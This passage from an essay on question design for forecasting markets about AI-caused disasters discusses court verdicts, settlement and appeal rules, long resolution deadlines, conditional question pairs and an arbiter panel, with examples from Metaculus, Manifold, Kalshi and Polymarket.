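The drawback is that the market usually ends without an answer. This one was void under its rules because there was no verdict before 2026. A later deadline wouldn't have helped, because the judge granted Harvard summary judgment on November 2, 2026, five weeks before the trial was due to start, and a summary judgment isn't a trial verdict. Forecasters who had correctly expected Harvard to win would still have received nothing. According to Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, the judge also emphasised that he hadn't determined the underlying question of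 whether Gino committed research misconduct.

The problem would be worse for AI disasters. In the illustrative numbers, there is only a 1% chance that a harm occurs and a suit over it is neither dismissed nor settled, so a question voided in all other cases would be void 99% of the time. Metaculus has historically voided about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues.

Voiding also creates a selection effect, because cases that reach a verdict aren't typical. Suppose families bring 100 suits against AI developers. In 50 the evidence is strong and the family would win 80% of trials, and in the other 50 it is weak and the family would win 20%. If every case went to trial, families would win half of them. But if developers settle 45 of the strong cases and 25 of the weak ones, families would win only nine of the remaining 30 trials. A market that is voided if there is no verdict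 should then trade at 30%, and a reader could wrongly conclude that developers are usually not to blame.

A question's condition determines which disasters it covers. On Manifold, traders can bet on which company is most to blame if an AI system is responsible for the deaths of at least 5,000 Americans by the end of 2027. The market is void if no such disaster happens. Its condition is the disaster itself, which is what forecasters care about, so it includes disasters that developers pay to keep out of court. But traders who think a disaster is unlikely expect to get their money back whatever they bet, so they have little reason to research the companies.

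### Rules for settlements and appeals

Some court-based markets have hardly any rules. ClearMarket's *Will The New York Times win its lawsuit against OpenAI?* (2026) reproduces a Kalshi contract whose rules are one sentence long. The contract resolves Yes if the federal court in Manhattan rules against OpenAI on copyright or on any other claim in the newspaper's suit. The contract's title mentions only copyright, so it would not match a Yes resolution if the Times won only on another claim. The rules don't mention settlements or appeals.

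In June 2026 that contract traded at 57%. If a settlement resolves it to No, that price implies at most a 43% chance of settlement before a finding, and less if OpenAI might win or the case might run past the end of 2027. If the chance of settlement were 40%, the Times would need a 95% chance of winning by that deadline when the case doesn't settle. Given how often such cases settle, the price looks too high, though only about $30,000 had been traded.

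Kalshi's template shows how detailed the rules for such a question can be. It determines the winner first by who receives more money, then by who wins the larger claims, then by who benefits if the case ends without a ruling. A party that receives a disclosed payment in a settlement counts as the winner. If the terms are sealed and no listed source reports within seven days who paid whom, nobody wins. The template has separate rules for mistrials, default judgments and partial summary judgments, and appeals don't count.

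Accrue's rules for Musk's case follow Kalshi's template almost line by line, with at least one difference. If a judge dismisses a case unprompted and doesn't say whether the plaintiff may sue again, Kalshi's template treats the dismissal as permanent and Accrue's rules don't. Other markets on the lawsuit had their own rules for settlements. Polymarket's *Elon Musk wins $10B settlement against Altman/OpenAI* counted a settlement just like a verdict, while Manifold's *Musk v OpenAI trial prop bets* counted one only if the parties officially filed it.

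These rules are good at deciding who won, but they aren't designed to establish what happened. Using them for a question about harm would be dangerous because a default judgment or a payment with no admission would count as a win. Both would be easy routes to a Yes that is very weak evidence of harm, and *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the common ways questions fail.

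For a question about harm, the rules could read:

> This question resolves Yes if a judge or jury in the United States finds that an AI model caused a single event that killed more than 50 people. The finding must appear in a verdict, a summary judgment ruling or a written decision after trial. If the court finds the cause but doesn't count the dead, the number comes from official death records. A settlement, consent judgment or default judgment counts only if the defendant admits in a public court document that its model caused the event. If a party appeals, the question stays open until the appeal ends or the resolution date arrives. A reversal cancels the finding only if the higher court decides that the evidence did not support it.

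Using death records to establish the number of deaths would help most with the threshold link, because a single family's case about an explosion could then be enough. Under the appeal rule, a factual finding that nobody overturned still counts even if, for example, a free-speech defence succeeds on appeal.

The main objection to counting settlements as No is that a developer can still avoid a Yes by settling, and no wording fixes that. Counting settlements as Yes would create false positives when companies settle only to avoid the nuisance of a lawsuit, and voiding the question after a settlement would bring back the selection effect. Counting them as No at least makes the direction of the error predictable.

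Long rules also cause problems, because traders skim them and then feel cheated. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* points out that every contract produces a loser, who has reason to complain to a regulator or sue if much depended on an undefined term. The law firm recommends defining key terms before trading begins. That helps, but traders can dispute even a simple word. They bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its US platform in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). The company then opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed over whether it was "live". "Caused" is harder to define than "live", and Metaculus forecasters have already had to guess whether a court-approved settlement counted as an order to pay.

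### A resolution date years after the harm

The sample question uses the same deadline for the harm and for the ruling. Separating them is the easiest improvement:

> The event must occur between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2031. The finding must come before January 1, 2042.

These are calendar dates because Metaculus advises against phrases such as "after the opening of this question", which become hard to interpret years later. Metaculus also generally prefers to index sums of money to inflation when a question runs for ten years or more. At 3% annual inflation, a $1 billion threshold would be worth about $640 million in today's money after 15 years, so a smaller disaster would pass it.

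If the harm window lasts T years, the question stays open for another D years, and the lag is exponential with a mean of m years, then

share confirmed = 1 − (m/T) × e^(−D/m) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

With T and m both at five years, an extra five years raises the share from 37% to 77%, and an extra ten raises it to 91%. An extension helps more under the more realistic assumption that every case takes at least two years and the rest of the lag averages three. The share then rises from 22% to 82% with five extra years and to 97% with ten.

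But it repairs only one link. With ten extra years, the illustrative probability of Yes goes from 0.2% to 0.5%.

The drawback of this improvement is a long wait. On an exchange that pays no interest, a trader who buys No ties up money for up to 15 years. If the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar paid in 15 years is worth 56 cents today, so a No contract that is almost certain to pay is worth about 55 cents. The price of Yes could therefore stay as high as 45 cents, for an event with a probability of 0.5%, before anyone who planned to hold No to the end could profit by correcting it. Paying interest on traders' money would remove most of this distortion. Metaculus forecasters don't bet money, but they would wait until 2042 for a score, when many may have changed jobs and would have little use for the track record.

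A rule for closing early would help with both:

> If nobody has filed a lawsuit alleging such an event by January 1, 2034, the question resolves No on that date.

This uses complaints to rule out a harm, which is what they are good for. It would miss a harm that stayed hidden for longer, as Volkswagen's extra pollution did for seven years. A trader holding Yes contracts could also keep the question open by filing a baseless suit for a few hundred dollars.

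### Separate questions for the harm and the ruling

A single court-based question combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about lawyers. Two questions keep them apart:

> A. Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2031, will an AI model cause a single event that kills more than 50 people?
>
> B. If such an event occurs, will a US court find before January 1, 2042 that an AI model caused it?

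Metaculus has a format for this, the conditional pair, in which forecasters give the probability of one event if another happens and if it doesn't. Metaculus annuls the half whose condition turns out to be false. Only the "if Yes" half matters here, and its forecast would replace the five invented numbers after P(harm) with one estimate. With the later deadline, those five numbers give an estimate of about 5%.

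Splitting a question into parts can also improve forecasts. Bosse and colleagues had an AI system research three to five smaller questions before forecasting each of 500 larger ones, and its average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain is modest and the confidence intervals overlap, but the system did better with the smaller questions in 94% of resampled datasets.

Markets on Musk's lawsuit already split the question this way to some extent. One was about who would win, and another was Polymarket's *Will Elon Musk and Sam Altman settle?*, which at one point stood at 4%. Anyone pricing the first could take the probability of a settlement from the second.

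Question B has a familiar defect, which is that it would be void if no disaster happened, as it would be nine times out of ten in the example. Metaculus discourages questions that rely on other questions to define their terms, because the definitions get lost, so both questions should state in full what counts as the event.

The larger objection is that somebody still has to answer question A, which may be fairly easy for a sudden disaster. Bosse and colleagues found that the absence of news is good evidence that a high-profile event didn't happen, but poor evidence about obscure ones. Newspapers would widely report an explosion that killed 70 people but not a slight rise in the suicide rate, so question A is limited to a single event.

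The Manifold market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives* is a version of question A. Its creator promised not to bet on it. At one point traders put the chance at 25% by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030. Applying the illustrative legal links to that 71% would give a price of 1.6% for a court-based version.

The discussion under the market shows how much judgment the creator needs. The creator would resolve it No if terrorists used ChatGPT to build a bomb they could have built from a manual, but Yes if the model invented a much more powerful bomb. One commenter suggested that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage might already count if a chatbot had written the faulty code, but the creator hesitated to blame the AI for code that a human had reviewed and submitted. If an event fell in between, the creator planned to void the year in question. Another commenter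 objected that this would take back profits people had already made, and proposed resolving such cases to a percentage, which the creator thought would be too subjective.

### A panel, with courts as a later check

If somebody has to use judgment, it's better to choose that person before the disaster. In the 2016 bet on cultured meat, the arbiter came in only at the end. The LessWrong post *Systematizing Epistemics* says question writers can either put all the details in the rules at the start or state principles and a procedure for deciding details as they come up. It argues that writers should choose deliberately instead of defaulting to detailed rules. A commenter objected that the post also calls for well-specified criteria, which pushes writers back towards detailed rules. For AI disasters, some mixture is probably unavoidable, since nobody can list in advance every way a model might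 kill people.

The wording could be:

> A panel of five people decides whether the event occurred. Forecasters who expect the event name two members, forecasters who doubt it name two, and those four choose the fifth. No member may hold a position in this market or shares in an AI developer. If a public body with the legal power to demand evidence has published a report on the cause, the panel follows the report or explains in writing why the evidence contradicts it. The question resolves Yes if at least four of the five members are at least 90% confident that an AI model caused the event, and No otherwise. The panel publishes its reasons by December 31, 2032. A later court finding does not change the answer, but the platform publishes the finding next to the panel's decision.

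If such a panel recognised 90% of critical harms and wrongly declared a critical harm in 1% of five-year periods without any, a forecaster who started at 10% would go to 91% after a Yes and to about 1% after a No. These numbers are also invented, but the panel could be considerably less accurate and still be more informative than a court-based question whose No leaves the forecaster at 9.8%.

One objection to panels is that their judgments are subjective. Two people can agree on every fact about the terrorist's bomb and still disagree about whether the model caused the deaths. People who know enough about AI to serve on a panel will also tend to have strong views about its dangers, and some will have publicly predicted a catastrophe or denied that one was coming. Letting each side name members balances these views but doesn't remove them. Adding members helps less than one might hope. If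 five people were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right 94% of the time, but five people who had read the same news reports would make many of the same mistakes.

A panel also can't make a developer hand over its logs, so it would depend on an official investigation to get them. The investigators might answer to a government that wanted a particular result or had been running the system itself. The wording therefore lets the panel disagree with the official report if it gives reasons.

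Some platforms would have to make an exception. Metaculus' *Question Writing* allows exceptions to the site's 15-minute limit for questions that are important enough. The site's checklist also lets third parties publish the result that settles a question, so an outside panel could probably qualify.

If courts serve as a check on the panel, some people may be paid on an answer that a judge later contradicts. Holding back everyone's money until the last appeal would prevent this, but it would bring back the delay the panel was meant to avoid. The check would also be rare, because on the illustrative numbers courts would eventually reach a sufficient finding in only about 6% of critical harms, mostly disputed ones. A panel that courts contradicted in a third of those cases might still have been right about nearly all the others.
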